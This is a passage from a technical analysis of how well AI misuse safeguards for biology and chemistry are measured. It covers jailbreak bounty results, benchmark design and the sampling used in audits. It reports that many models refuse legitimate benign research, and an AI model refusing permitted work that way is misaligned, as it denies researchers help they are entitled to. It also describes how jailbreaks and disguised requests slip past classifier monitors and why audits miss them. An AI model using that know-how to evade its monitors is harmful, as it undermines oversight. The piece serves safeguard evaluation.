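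The model's own refusals and the monitor may also fail on the same requests. In the 2025 tests, the ChatGPT agent model responded unsafely to 12.1% of hard prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs. Multiplying that by the monitor's 16.2% miss rate gives 2.0%, but that estimate of how often both fail is right only if the monitor misses 16.2% of those unsafe answers. A request that gets past the model's refusals may be more likely than average to get past the monitor. OpenAI says it now trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. This should help, but only an end-to-end test can measure by how much.

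### Serious failures per thousand attempts

The other approach is to let people attack the complete system and count how often they break it. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all eight. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" if a strategy got harmful answers to at least six of the questions.

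Serious failures were rare, so their number is subject to a lot of chance. The Poisson distribution describes how such counts vary when each attempt has the same tiny probability of success. A count of one, for example, is consistent at the 95% level with a true average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 failures. Dividing both limits by 198 thousand queries gives the interval in the last row, and the other rows follow in the same way:

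| System | Serious failures | Tester queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe plus classifier (the final system) | 1 | about 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

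Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but these intervals all overlap, so they don't support that ranking. If the final system and the older design had the same true failure rate, the final system would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. One more success by a tester would have doubled its rate to 0.010 and put it behind both the cascade and the exchange classifier.

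The evidence that the newer designs as a group beat the old one is somewhat better. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but grouping the designs after seeing the results weakens the evidence.

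More testing could have settled the comparison. At its measured rate, the final system would have had three or four serious failures in 695,000 queries. If the two systems were equally robust and received equal testing, a split of 13 to 4 would happen only about 2% of the time.

The Poisson intervals also assume that the campaigns were alike, but they weren't. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, and stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. They also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower attacks. The sample rubrics probably made testers more effective, while removing the allowance may have encouraged careless attempts that only increase the denominator. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet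 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a change of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

Even the number of queries counted depends partly on how strict the gate is. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter gate puts more users above that threshold, which increases the denominator and lowers the failure rate. Queries from a very careful tester who was rarely blocked would not be counted.

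### Why this is not a false-negative rate

The final system's rate of 0.005 per thousand, or 0.0005%, is the number of successful *strategies* divided by all queries. It is not the share of harmful requests that get through, or false-negative rate, which is missed harmful exchanges divided by all harmful exchanges.

Suppose testers send 100,000 queries, of which 40,000 lead to harmful exchanges, and the gate misses 400 of those. Its false-negative rate is 1%. Suppose also that only two strategies got answers to six or more of the eight questions, and the other misses came from strategies that got five or fewer. The gate then has two serious failures in 100,000 queries, or 0.002%. Both rates are correct, although the first is 500 times the second.

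A strategy that gets full answers to five of the eight questions counts as zero failures, even if an attacker needed only one of those answers. A strategy that gets full answers to all eight counts as one failure, however many harmful exchanges it involved. The denominator includes harmless warm-up questions and requests that the model would have refused anyway, so testers can lower the rate by sending more queries that have no chance of succeeding, without improving the gate.

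Hours of effort are harder to inflate in this way. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from activity logs that the final system faced 1,736 hours of attacks. The 198,000 queries therefore averaged nearly two a minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on one another. One serious failure in 1,736 hours is easier to interpret than one in 198,000 queries, but it is no more precise, because under the same Poisson limits the true average could be anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per failure.

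### Attackers who adapt

Some people would object to publishing a miss rate at all, because attackers adapt to the gate. A medical test has a reasonably stable false-negative rate because symptoms don't change in response to the test, but attackers see which requests the gate blocks and change them. The mix of attacks therefore depends on the gate, and a miss rate measured on last year's attacks may be nearly irrelevant to this year's.

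In the first five days of Anthropic's public test in February 2025, nobody got past all eight questions. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline. The calculated failure rate would have risen from zero on the fifth day to above zero by the seventh, even though Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. This also makes it doubtful that the probability of failure is constant, as the Poisson intervals require.

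Fixed sets also go out of date. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts aimed at earlier GPT models, then ran the prompts on newer models without the gate. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The published intervals imply about 400 prompts, so about 11 worked on Astra. The older models scored low because the prompts were designed to beat them, and Astra's score may be high partly because nobody aimed the prompts at it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation, but the attacks still weren't adapted to Astra.

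Patching known attacks makes the score on a fixed test set even harder to interpret. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. A gate that now blocks all seven would score 100% on a test set made from them, but that score wouldn't measure how long it would take to find an eighth.

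Even a stable miss rate would understate a persistent attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra account for this by reporting success by the number of attempts allowed. With 20 attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. These tests also cover the model without its gate, but the same method would work for a gate.

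However, a harmful project may need many answers. OpenAI's threat model assumes that a person would need repeated, tailored help over a long period, during which the company could ban the account. If the attacker has to find a new way past the gate for each answer, a gate that misses some requests can still make the whole project impractical. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the attacker can find it once and reuse it. Developers therefore have good reason to count universal jailbreaks separately, even though the counts are too small to rank systems.

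A gate's miss rate does depend on who is attacking it, as the objection says, but measurement is still useful. "Testers who could earn up to $35,000 found one serious failure in about 1,736 hours" is informative if the reader also knows what the testers had to work with. In the February 2025 test, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find this out by trying to follow the instructions. Astra's outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Some of OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Testers with this much help find failures sooner than an outsider would, so the hours probably underestimate how long an equally skilled attacker would need.

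Figures for the effort spent on attacks are useful only when reported with the results. OpenAI says that one part of its automated attacks on Astra's biology and cybersecurity safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It also says its searches found new jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but not how many. Without that number, a reader can't work out how much computing it takes to find a jailbreak.

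Someone with more skill or better tools than the testers may need far less time. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme, no tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

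## How the choice of test questions changes both rates

A gate's error rates depend on which questions the tester picks, even when nobody is attacking it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 100% of the biology prompts they counted as dangerous and 33% of those they counted as benign. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the same model refused 60% of their hazardous science questions and 57% of their benign ones. The system appears to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones fairly well on the first set of questions but hardly at all on the second.

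### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers have known since at least 1978 that a diagnostic test can look falsely good if the study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, as Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that year in the New England Journal of Medicine. Suppose a blood test catches nearly all advanced tumours but misses most small ones. A study that recruits mostly patients with advanced cancer will report a high sensitivity, but the test's sensitivity will be lower in a clinic that sees mostly early cases. The study can also understate the false-positive rate if its cancer-free group consists of young volunteers and leaves out patients with other illnesses.

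The spectrum effect is the change in measured error rates when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Many writers call it spectrum bias, but *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses "effect" because a test's performance really varies between groups, so each rate can be correct for the people in its study.

The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. The factor of 14 presumably refers to odds, since a percentage could hardly rise that much. The effect is also easy to produce on purpose. For *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, researchers dropped the 241 of 856 blood samples with intermediate antibody levels, which left only clear positives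 and negatives.

For a gate, the arithmetic is a weighted average. Take an invented gate that treats four kinds of request as follows, and two test sets that contain them in different proportions:

| Kind of item | Share the gate flags | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 95% | 90% of harmful items | 30% of harmful items |
| Disguised harmful | 40% | 10% of harmful items | 70% of harmful items |
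| Ordinary benign | 1% | 90% of benign items | 20% of benign items |
| Benign but close to the boundary | 30% | 10% of benign items | 80% of benign items |

On test A the gate has a sensitivity of 89.5% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. On test B the figures are 56.5% and 24.2%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, falls from 0.86 to 0.32, although the gate treats each kind of request exactly as before. (A J of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0 means the gate flags harmful and benign items equally often.)

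Medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to get unusually clear-cut cases, according to the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*. Benchmark writers also collect harmful and benign items separately, but they often look for unusually hard cases, so the error rates measured on their benchmarks may well be higher than those users would see.

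### Three versions of one request

Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tried to control for the subject of the request by matching their prompts. They wrote 47 triples, or 141 prompts. All three prompts in a triple set the same protein-design task, but each names a different target:

- the benign prompt names a human protein
- the borderline prompt names a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens
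- the dual-use prompt names a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is on the US list of controlled pathogens or needs the highest level of containment

In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models. For each model they computed J, the share of dual-use prompts it refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. They left out the borderline prompts.

xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones, so its J was 0.787, the highest of the 19. Its overall refusal rate, 46.3%, was only the seventh highest. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but was the least selective of the strict systems. It refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones, so its J was only 0.038.

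J also changed between versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused about a third of the benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so J fell from 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues count 23 prompts, 21 of them benign, that Opus 4.7 usually refused and its predecessors usually answered, and none that changed from usually refused to usually answered.

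Matching keeps the task the same within each triple, but the benign refusal rate still depends on which tasks are in the set. Across the four Claude models tested, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for making a protein more stable, with enzyme design at 83.6%. Without the 11 triples on enzyme design and stability, the average benign refusal rate for these models would have been about 32% instead of about 45%.

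### Is refusing a dual-use prompt a correct detection?

Using J this way assumes that a system should refuse the dual-use prompts. One of them asks for a protein that binds tightly to staphylococcal enterotoxin A, a bacterial toxin, as part of a research programme. Such a protein could be the starting point for a treatment or a detection kit.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) labels a very similar request as legitimate. The request is for peptides that bind to α-cobratoxin, a toxin in cobra venom, and the paper notes that it resembles work on antivenoms. RefusalBench's rules would presumably classify a request about this toxin as dual-use. A gate that blocks all such requests would therefore gain sensitivity on RefusalBench but refuse more legitimate work on BioSecBench-Refusal.

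Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context and that they can't confirm whether refusing them is correct. They also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts with no defensive or medical purpose and used them to calculate a second J. The last column below goes further and treats all 141 main prompts as legitimate research, so J becomes the refusal rate on the 15 harmful prompts minus the overall refusal rate on the main prompts. This assumption is extreme, since reasonable people would want some of the dual-use prompts refused.

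| System | Overall refusal rate | J, dual-use prompts count as harmful | J, only the 15 openly harmful prompts count as harmful | J, the same 15 as harmful and all 141 others as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
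| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Google's Gemini rises from eighth of the 19 to second when only the openly harmful prompts count as harmful, and to first when the dual-use and borderline prompts also count as benign. Grok drops from first to fifth under the last assumption. Whether Grok is the best discriminator therefore depends partly on a judgement about toxin research, and 15 prompts are too few to determine close rankings. The decline from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is much better supported, because J falls by around 65% under all three assumptions.

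### What counts as a refusal

RefusalBench reports refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% in its abstract, but from 0.6% to 94.9% in a passage of its results. The ranges seem to differ because the paper defines refusal in two ways. The main tables count direct refusals, where the model declines, and indirect ones, where it deflects or answers a narrower question. The methods section instead counts direct refusals and "non-responsive" replies, which are empty, cut off or off-topic.

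For Amazon's Nova Pro, the published breakdowns imply three direct or indirect refusals out of 705 replies, which is the 0.4% in the main table. Counting direct refusals and non-responsive replies instead gives four, which is the 0.6% in the text.

Most models' benign refusal rates barely differ between the main table and the supplement, but DeepSeek R1's is 0.4% in the main table and 11.9% in the supplement. Weidener and colleagues say R1 follows its own refusal logic and mostly refuses requests to write bioinformatics scripts. But 0.4% of 235 benign replies is a single refusal, so this pattern almost certainly consists of cut-off or empty replies and probably has nothing to do with safety.

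Partial answers cause a bigger problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of dual-use prompts and gave hedged, incomplete answers to another 64.3%. These incomplete answers count as failures to refuse, whether the model withheld the dangerous part or gave it with a disclaimer. Weidener and colleagues say they would have to analyse the answers' content to tell which the model did.

### Hazards hidden in the data

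Wintermute and colleagues designed their benchmark so that the wording of a request would be a poor guide to its danger. They wrote 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research, many with alarming vocabulary, and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks whose hazard is hidden in an attached file. In one Red-Team task, the user requests help producing a protein without mentioning that it is a toxin. The model has to analyse the attached sequence to find that out.

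The tests covered 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files and run tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, which gives a negative J if Routine tasks count as benign.

This result shows that many systems miss hazards that are visible only in the data. It doesn't mean that these systems would stop more ordinary biologists than attackers. The tasks were chosen so that Routine ones sound dangerous and hazardous ones sound harmless, and the test doesn't include attackers who openly ask for a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues also warn that Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that a good system might refuse some of them. They include these tasks to measure how strict a system is, and leave developers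 to decide how strict it should be.

Across the 16 configurations, the refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this to mean that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Three gates that flagged 10%, 20% and 30% of benign tasks, and 60%, 70% and 80% of harmful ones, would have a correlation of 1, even though each had a J of 0.5. A high correlation shows that some systems are stricter than others on both kinds of task, which can happen whether or not they discriminate well. The 16 configurations also come from only four companies, and half of them use Claude models, so they are far from independent.

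Most systems refused more of the tasks with alarming words than of the tasks with hidden hazards, which is the better evidence for the wording explanation.

### Separating provider blocks from model refusals

All these refusal rates describe whole systems, so each may combine refusals by the model with blocks by the gate. To separate the two, testers have to look at the raw output of the API, the interface through which programs use the model. Anthropic's API marks a block with a stop code, while OpenAI's and xAI's return a fixed sentence. Wintermute and colleagues searched for these signatures, then had another model read the remaining runs for refusals that the tested model wrote. They say that Google also runs a filter but list no signature for it, so the split for Gemini is harder to check.

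The provider blocked 40% of the Routine attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%, or about 7% of the 60% that reached it. These figures don't show how the model would have responded to the blocked attempts, so the 4% is not its refusal rate without the gate.

GPT-5.5's 40% block rate may also be slightly low, because Wintermute and colleagues count runs that produced no usable result as not blocked. About 10% of all runs failed this way. If GPT-5.5 had the same share of failed runs, leaving them out would raise its block rate to about 44%.

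Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task should be refused, without performing it. In one harness, GPT-5.5's own refusals of Routine tasks rose to 20% of all attempts, while the provider still blocked 40%. On Red-Team tasks, correct refusals by GPT-5.5 and Grok ranged from 14.5% to 19.6%, compared with 13% when the models had to perform the tasks. Wintermute and colleagues see promise in this approach, but for GPT-5.5 the increase in refusals of legitimate work looks larger than the increase in detected hazards. They describe the estimates as preliminary because the gate left few tasks for the models to judge.

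RefusalBench suggests that its Claude figures mostly measure Anthropic's gate. In the test with 15 openly harmful prompts, every Claude refusal came back as filtered content. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also refused similar shares of the benign prompts in the main set (32.9%, 33.3% and 32.3%), as one would expect from three models behind the same gate.

Changing the instructions given to the model also had little effect on Claude's refusal rate. When Weidener and colleagues told models to refuse if in doubt, Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing 86.7% of a 36-prompt sample. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% under all the instructions they tried. This suggests that a filter outside the model was causing the refusals, although a rate already near 100% could not have risen much.

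One of their arguments for this view, that 99.8% of Claude's refusals have the same reason code, "safety policy", is weaker than it looks. They assigned that code automatically to filtered replies, without showing them to the judges who coded the others. The figure therefore mostly confirms that the replies were filtered, and is little evidence of how the filter works.

Grok's J of 0.787 is harder to attribute, because RefusalBench doesn't separate refusals by xAI's filter from refusals by the model itself. The ranking may therefore compare one company's filter with another company's model.

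### Classifiers tested without a model

The simplest way to isolate a gate's effect is to test the classifier alone, which outsiders can do only if the developer publishes it. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports such a test of six open classifiers. LatchBio sells biology software, and its staff helped write BioSecBench-Refusal. It has an interest in the result because its customers would benefit from fewer blocks on legitimate research.

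LatchBio took 33 Red-Team and 40 Routine tasks from the benchmark and pasted the attached files into the text. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier caught 76% of the Red-Team tasks and refused 55% of the Routine tasks. Its J, the difference between those rates, is 0.21, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.42 because there were so few tasks. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier caught 9% and refused about 12%, so its J is slightly below zero.

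LatchBio's headline scores match the geometric mean of the share of threats caught and the share of legitimate work accepted. LatchBio says that Llama Guard 4 leads with 58%, that Nemotron scores about 28%, and that most of the classifiers fail to beat a coin flip. Nemotron caught 9% of threats and accepted 88% of legitimate work, which gives √(0.09 × 0.88) ≈ 0.28. Those two rates show that it hardly discriminates on these tasks, but it still got about 38 of the 73 right, or 52%. Its score is lower than that because the geometric mean penalizes a lopsided threshold, and a reader who took 28% for accuracy would think Nemotron was wrong nearly three times out of four.

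Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, gives each item a continuous score. LatchBio found that a randomly chosen threat scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task only 41% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This comparison uses the scores directly, so a poorly chosen threshold can't explain the result. With 73 items, the 95% interval is about 28% to 54%, so the classifier may be no worse than chance on these tasks, but even the top of that range is only slightly better than guessing.

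Llama Guard 4 has a category for weapons of mass destruction, but it used this category 34 times on legitimate research and only 3 times on threats. It caught most of the real threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", probably because the text contained scripts or long sequences. Pasting in the files may therefore have produced some of the 76%, and the classifier might catch fewer threats if it saw only the user's request.

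The classifiers also had little chance of finding some of the hazards because they couldn't run the software a biologist would use to identify a sequence. Four of the six used their own general safety categories, and only Llama Guard 4's mention biological weapons explicitly. LatchBio says its test covers one layer of protection and shouldn't be used to judge the large AI companies' complete systems. The test is good evidence that these open classifiers can't find biological hazards hidden in data, but much weaker evidence about a gate that Anthropic or OpenAI has trained on biology and that also scores the answer.

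### Benign questions with dangerous words

Li and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, cover biology, chemistry and ten other fields, including medicine, physics, economics and law. They used language models to generate 2,400 hazardous and 600 benign questions, and human annotators checked them all. To make the benign questions, they kept the dangerous words from hazardous questions and changed the purpose to defence, detection or treatment. One example is how an emergency department should handle a patient who may have inhaled anthrax.

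Four models appear in both this benchmark and RefusalBench:

| Model | Benchmark | Harmful refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | RefusalBench | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SciHazard | 59.6% | 56.7% | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RefusalBench | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SciHazard | 54.5% | 74.8% | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | RefusalBench | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 |
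| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SciHazard | 58.0% | 22.8% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | RefusalBench | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | SciHazard | 53.7% | 54.7% | −0.01 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's safety filter blocks legitimate questions more readily than hazardous ones. The mix of subjects could explain much of this. Five of the 12 fields, such as law and economics, involve no dangerous substances, and a gate for biological and chemical weapons should let through a question about financial fraud. If both sets of questions were spread evenly over the fields, a gate that blocked everything in the seven physical sciences and nothing else would refuse 58% of the harmful questions and 58% of the benign ones. The result for Opus 4.6 is close to this, though that may be a coincidence. The main results pool all 12 fields, so they don't include a separate rate for chemistry.

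The hazardous questions also range from mild to catastrophic, while every dual-use prompt in RefusalBench names a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. A classifier that focuses on the worst dangers will have a lower measured sensitivity when many of the test questions are mild.

The scoring may also affect the rates. In SciHazard, a reply counts as a refusal only if it contains a typical refusal phrase and no useful content. Under that rule, an empty reply caused by a provider's block would count as an answer. Li and colleagues don't explain how they handled empty replies, so the refusal rates, Claude's in particular, could be too low.

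These explanations are incomplete, because Gemini's J rises on SciHazard, and J should fall for every model if the questions were simply harder. Part of the reason may be that Gemini hedges on protein-design tasks, and RefusalBench doesn't count hedging as refusing. DeepSeek R1 has a J of about zero on both benchmarks, although it refused almost nothing on one and more than half of the questions on the other. The ranking of two systems can reverse when the questions change, so adding a fixed amount to every score can't correct for a hard benchmark.

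### Prompts that depend on who is asking

SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra, describes its own benchmark in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The benchmark has 542 prompts written by 15 experts with PhDs. Of these, 249 ask for information that no user should get, 149 concern dual-use research that only verified researchers should get help with, and 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous topics.

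This makes the label for dual-use research depend on the user, which seems more sensible than one label for everyone. But in its published score, SecureBio counts the 149 dual-use prompts as ones a model should refuse. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 63%. A reader who thinks ordinary users should get help with such research would judge all of those responses correct.

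The 52 models varied widely in how many of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts they refused, from under 10% to almost 100%. They differed much less on the harmless prompts, and even the strictest answered 75%. SecureBio concludes that needless refusal is a problem in only a minority of models, while Wintermute and colleagues found that many systems refused a large share of legitimate work. Both can be right because their harmless test items differ. SecureBio asks questions about biology, while Wintermute and colleagues set research tasks with attached data, which take many steps and give the gate more text that could trigger a refusal. SecureBio found that the wrongly refused prompts were mostly those closest to dangerous topics, so including more such prompts would raise the rate of needless refusal.

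### Which differences come from the gates

The five tests differ in what they count as harmful and benign, and in what they test:

| Test | Counted as harmful | Counted as benign | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues | Protein design involving toxins or tightly controlled organisms, with a legitimate purpose | The same tasks with human proteins | Whole systems, 19 models | 47 prompts in each of three classes, plus 15 openly harmful |
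| BioSecBench-Refusal, by Wintermute and colleagues | Fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the data | Tasks based on published research, often with alarming words | Whole systems, 16 configurations, with blocks counted separately | 46 harmful, 61 benign |
| Classifier test, by LatchBio | Hidden-hazard tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal | Published-research tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal | Six classifiers alone | 33 harmful, 40 benign |
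| SciHazard, by Li and colleagues | Misuse questions in 12 fields, from mild to catastrophic | Questions about defence, detection or treatment with the same dangerous words | Whole systems, 31 models and research agents | 2,400 harmful, 600 benign |
| BioTIER, by SecureBio | Catastrophic-risk information and restricted dual-use research | Harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary | Whole systems, 52 models | 398 harmful, 144 benign |

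When the prompts stay the same, a change in the results must come from the system. The clearest case involving a gate is Google's addition of API-level blocks to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over three months, SecureBio saw the model's refusals of dangerous and dual-use prompts rise by almost 30%, without the model performing worse on the harmless ones. The system therefore became better at distinguishing the two groups, at least on this set of prompts.

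Opus 4.6 and 4.7 received the same prompts, so the increase in benign refusals from 4.6 to 4.7 is also a real change in the system. The gate probably caused it, since it produced most of the Claude refusals in these tests, but a change in the model could have contributed. The gap between Grok and Kimi on identical prompts is real too, but the published figures don't show how much of it comes from the gates and how much from the models.

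The same Claude models have a J of about 0.67 on RefusalBench and about zero on SciHazard. The test questions probably explain most of this difference, although the scoring rules and test dates also differ. The questions also explain why so many systems have a negative J on BioSecBench-Refusal, where the suspicious words are in the legitimate tasks rather than the harmful ones. A developer could report a higher J without changing the gate by choosing the benchmark with the most favourable questions.

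## Which exchanges get checked, and how many are needed

When a developer tests a gate on production traffic, users supply the questions, but someone still has to read an exchange to decide whether it was harmful, and nobody can read them all. Reviewers tend to start with the flagged exchanges, which are few and may include real attacks. The gate's decisions therefore determine which exchanges get a reference label, which makes both measured error rates wrong.

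Medical researchers call this verification bias. Men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above a cut-off, so doctors learn a lot about the test's false alarms and very little about the cancers it misses. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals had verification bias. In an older review of 145 studies, 26% had it without their authors recognising it.

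### A clean audit of 1,000 exchanges

The gate in the earlier made-up example flagged 508 of a million exchanges, 8 of them harmful, and let 2 harmful ones through. Suppose reviewers read all 508 flagged exchanges and a random 1,000 of the 999,492 unflagged ones. The chance that their sample includes either of the two misses is about 0.2%, so they almost certainly end up with this table:

| | Flagged | Unflagged and read |
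|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 0 |
| Benign | 500 | 1,000 |

From these numbers they calculate a false-negative rate of 0 out of 8, or 0%, when the true rate is 20%. From the same table they calculate a false-positive rate of 500 out of 1,500, or 33%, when the true rate is 0.05%. Reviewers would probably notice that 33% is absurd for a gate that flags one exchange in 2,000, but the false-negative rate of zero is much easier to believe.

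What can they conclude from 1,000 clean exchanges? If a share p of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample therefore leaves a 95% upper bound of 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. They credit the formula to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval would end at about 3.7/n.)

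The bound for 1,000 clean exchanges is 0.3%, and 0.3% of 999,492 is about 3,000 misses. The gate's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 8 out of 3,008, or 0.27%. An audit that finds no misses in 1,000 exchanges is thus consistent with a gate that misses more than 99% of harmful exchanges.

### Reading only the technical exchanges

Reviewers can get a much tighter bound on sensitivity by checking the exchanges where misses are likely. About 9,492 of the unflagged exchanges concern biology or chemistry. If all 1,000 checks come from this group and find nothing, the bound is still 0.3%, but 0.3% of 9,492 is only about 28 misses. The sensitivity is then at least 8 out of 36, or about 22%.

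| Unflagged exchanges read, none harmful | Misses still possible | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from all traffic | 3,000 | 0.27% |
| 10,000 from all traffic | 300 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 from all traffic | 30 | 21% |
| 1,000 from technical traffic | 28 | 22%, if there are no misses elsewhere |

Reading 1,000 technical exchanges should find about as many misses as reading 100,000 random ones, because both samples include about a tenth of the technical exchanges, which contain the misses.

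The condition in the last row is a serious one because, at this scale, another classifier will have to decide which exchanges are technical. An attacker who calls chemical reagents "food flavorings" may get the exchange classified as cooking, and reviewers would never check it. To catch such cases, they would also have to sample the other 990,000 exchanges. Even if they checked 1,000 of those and found no misses, there could still be almost 3,000 among the 990,000.

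Even when the condition holds, 1,000 checks are too few to measure this gate's sensitivity, because none of the possible estimates is close to the true 80%. Reviewers have about an 80% chance of finding neither of the two misses, which gives an estimate of 100%. If they find one, they must count it as about nine and a half misses, and the estimate is 46%. If they find both, it is 30%.

### Sampling by classifier score

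The gate's score offers a finer way to choose. An exchange that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero, so reviewers can read a larger share of the high scorers. They then weight each miss they find by the number of exchanges it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number they read from it. Suppose they split 1,000 checks like this:

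| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Number read | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| Middling | 49,000 | 300 | 163 |
| Low | 949,492 | 200 | 4,747 |

If both misses scored just below the threshold, the plan works well. Reviewers have about a 50% chance of finding exactly one of them, which gives an estimate of two misses and a sensitivity of 80%. If they find neither or both, the sensitivity estimate is 100% or 67%, respectively, which isn't far off.

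If one of the misses had a low score, however, reviewers would have about a 0.02% chance of reading it. If they did, they would have to count it as 4,747 misses. If they found no misses among the 200 low scorers, the rule of three would still allow up to about 14,000 in that group, far more than the 3,000 that a plain random sample leaves possible. The weights keep the estimate right on average over many hypothetical audits, but a developer carries out only one, and its estimate can be far off.

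Low-scoring misses also matter most, because a jailbreak is an attempt to get a low score. The better it works, the less likely reviewers are to find it under this plan. They could instead pick exchanges using a signal the attacker wasn't trying to beat, such as the account's history or an unrelated classifier's score.

Two-stage gates already sort traffic in this way. In Anthropic's production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full gate refused 0.05%, so the second classifier passed about 54,500 of every million exchanges. If a sample of 1,000 from that group contained no misses, the whole group could still contain about 164. Only the probe scored the other 945,000. A developer could also run the second classifier on a random few thousand of those, which would take little compute and might reveal some of the probe's misses.

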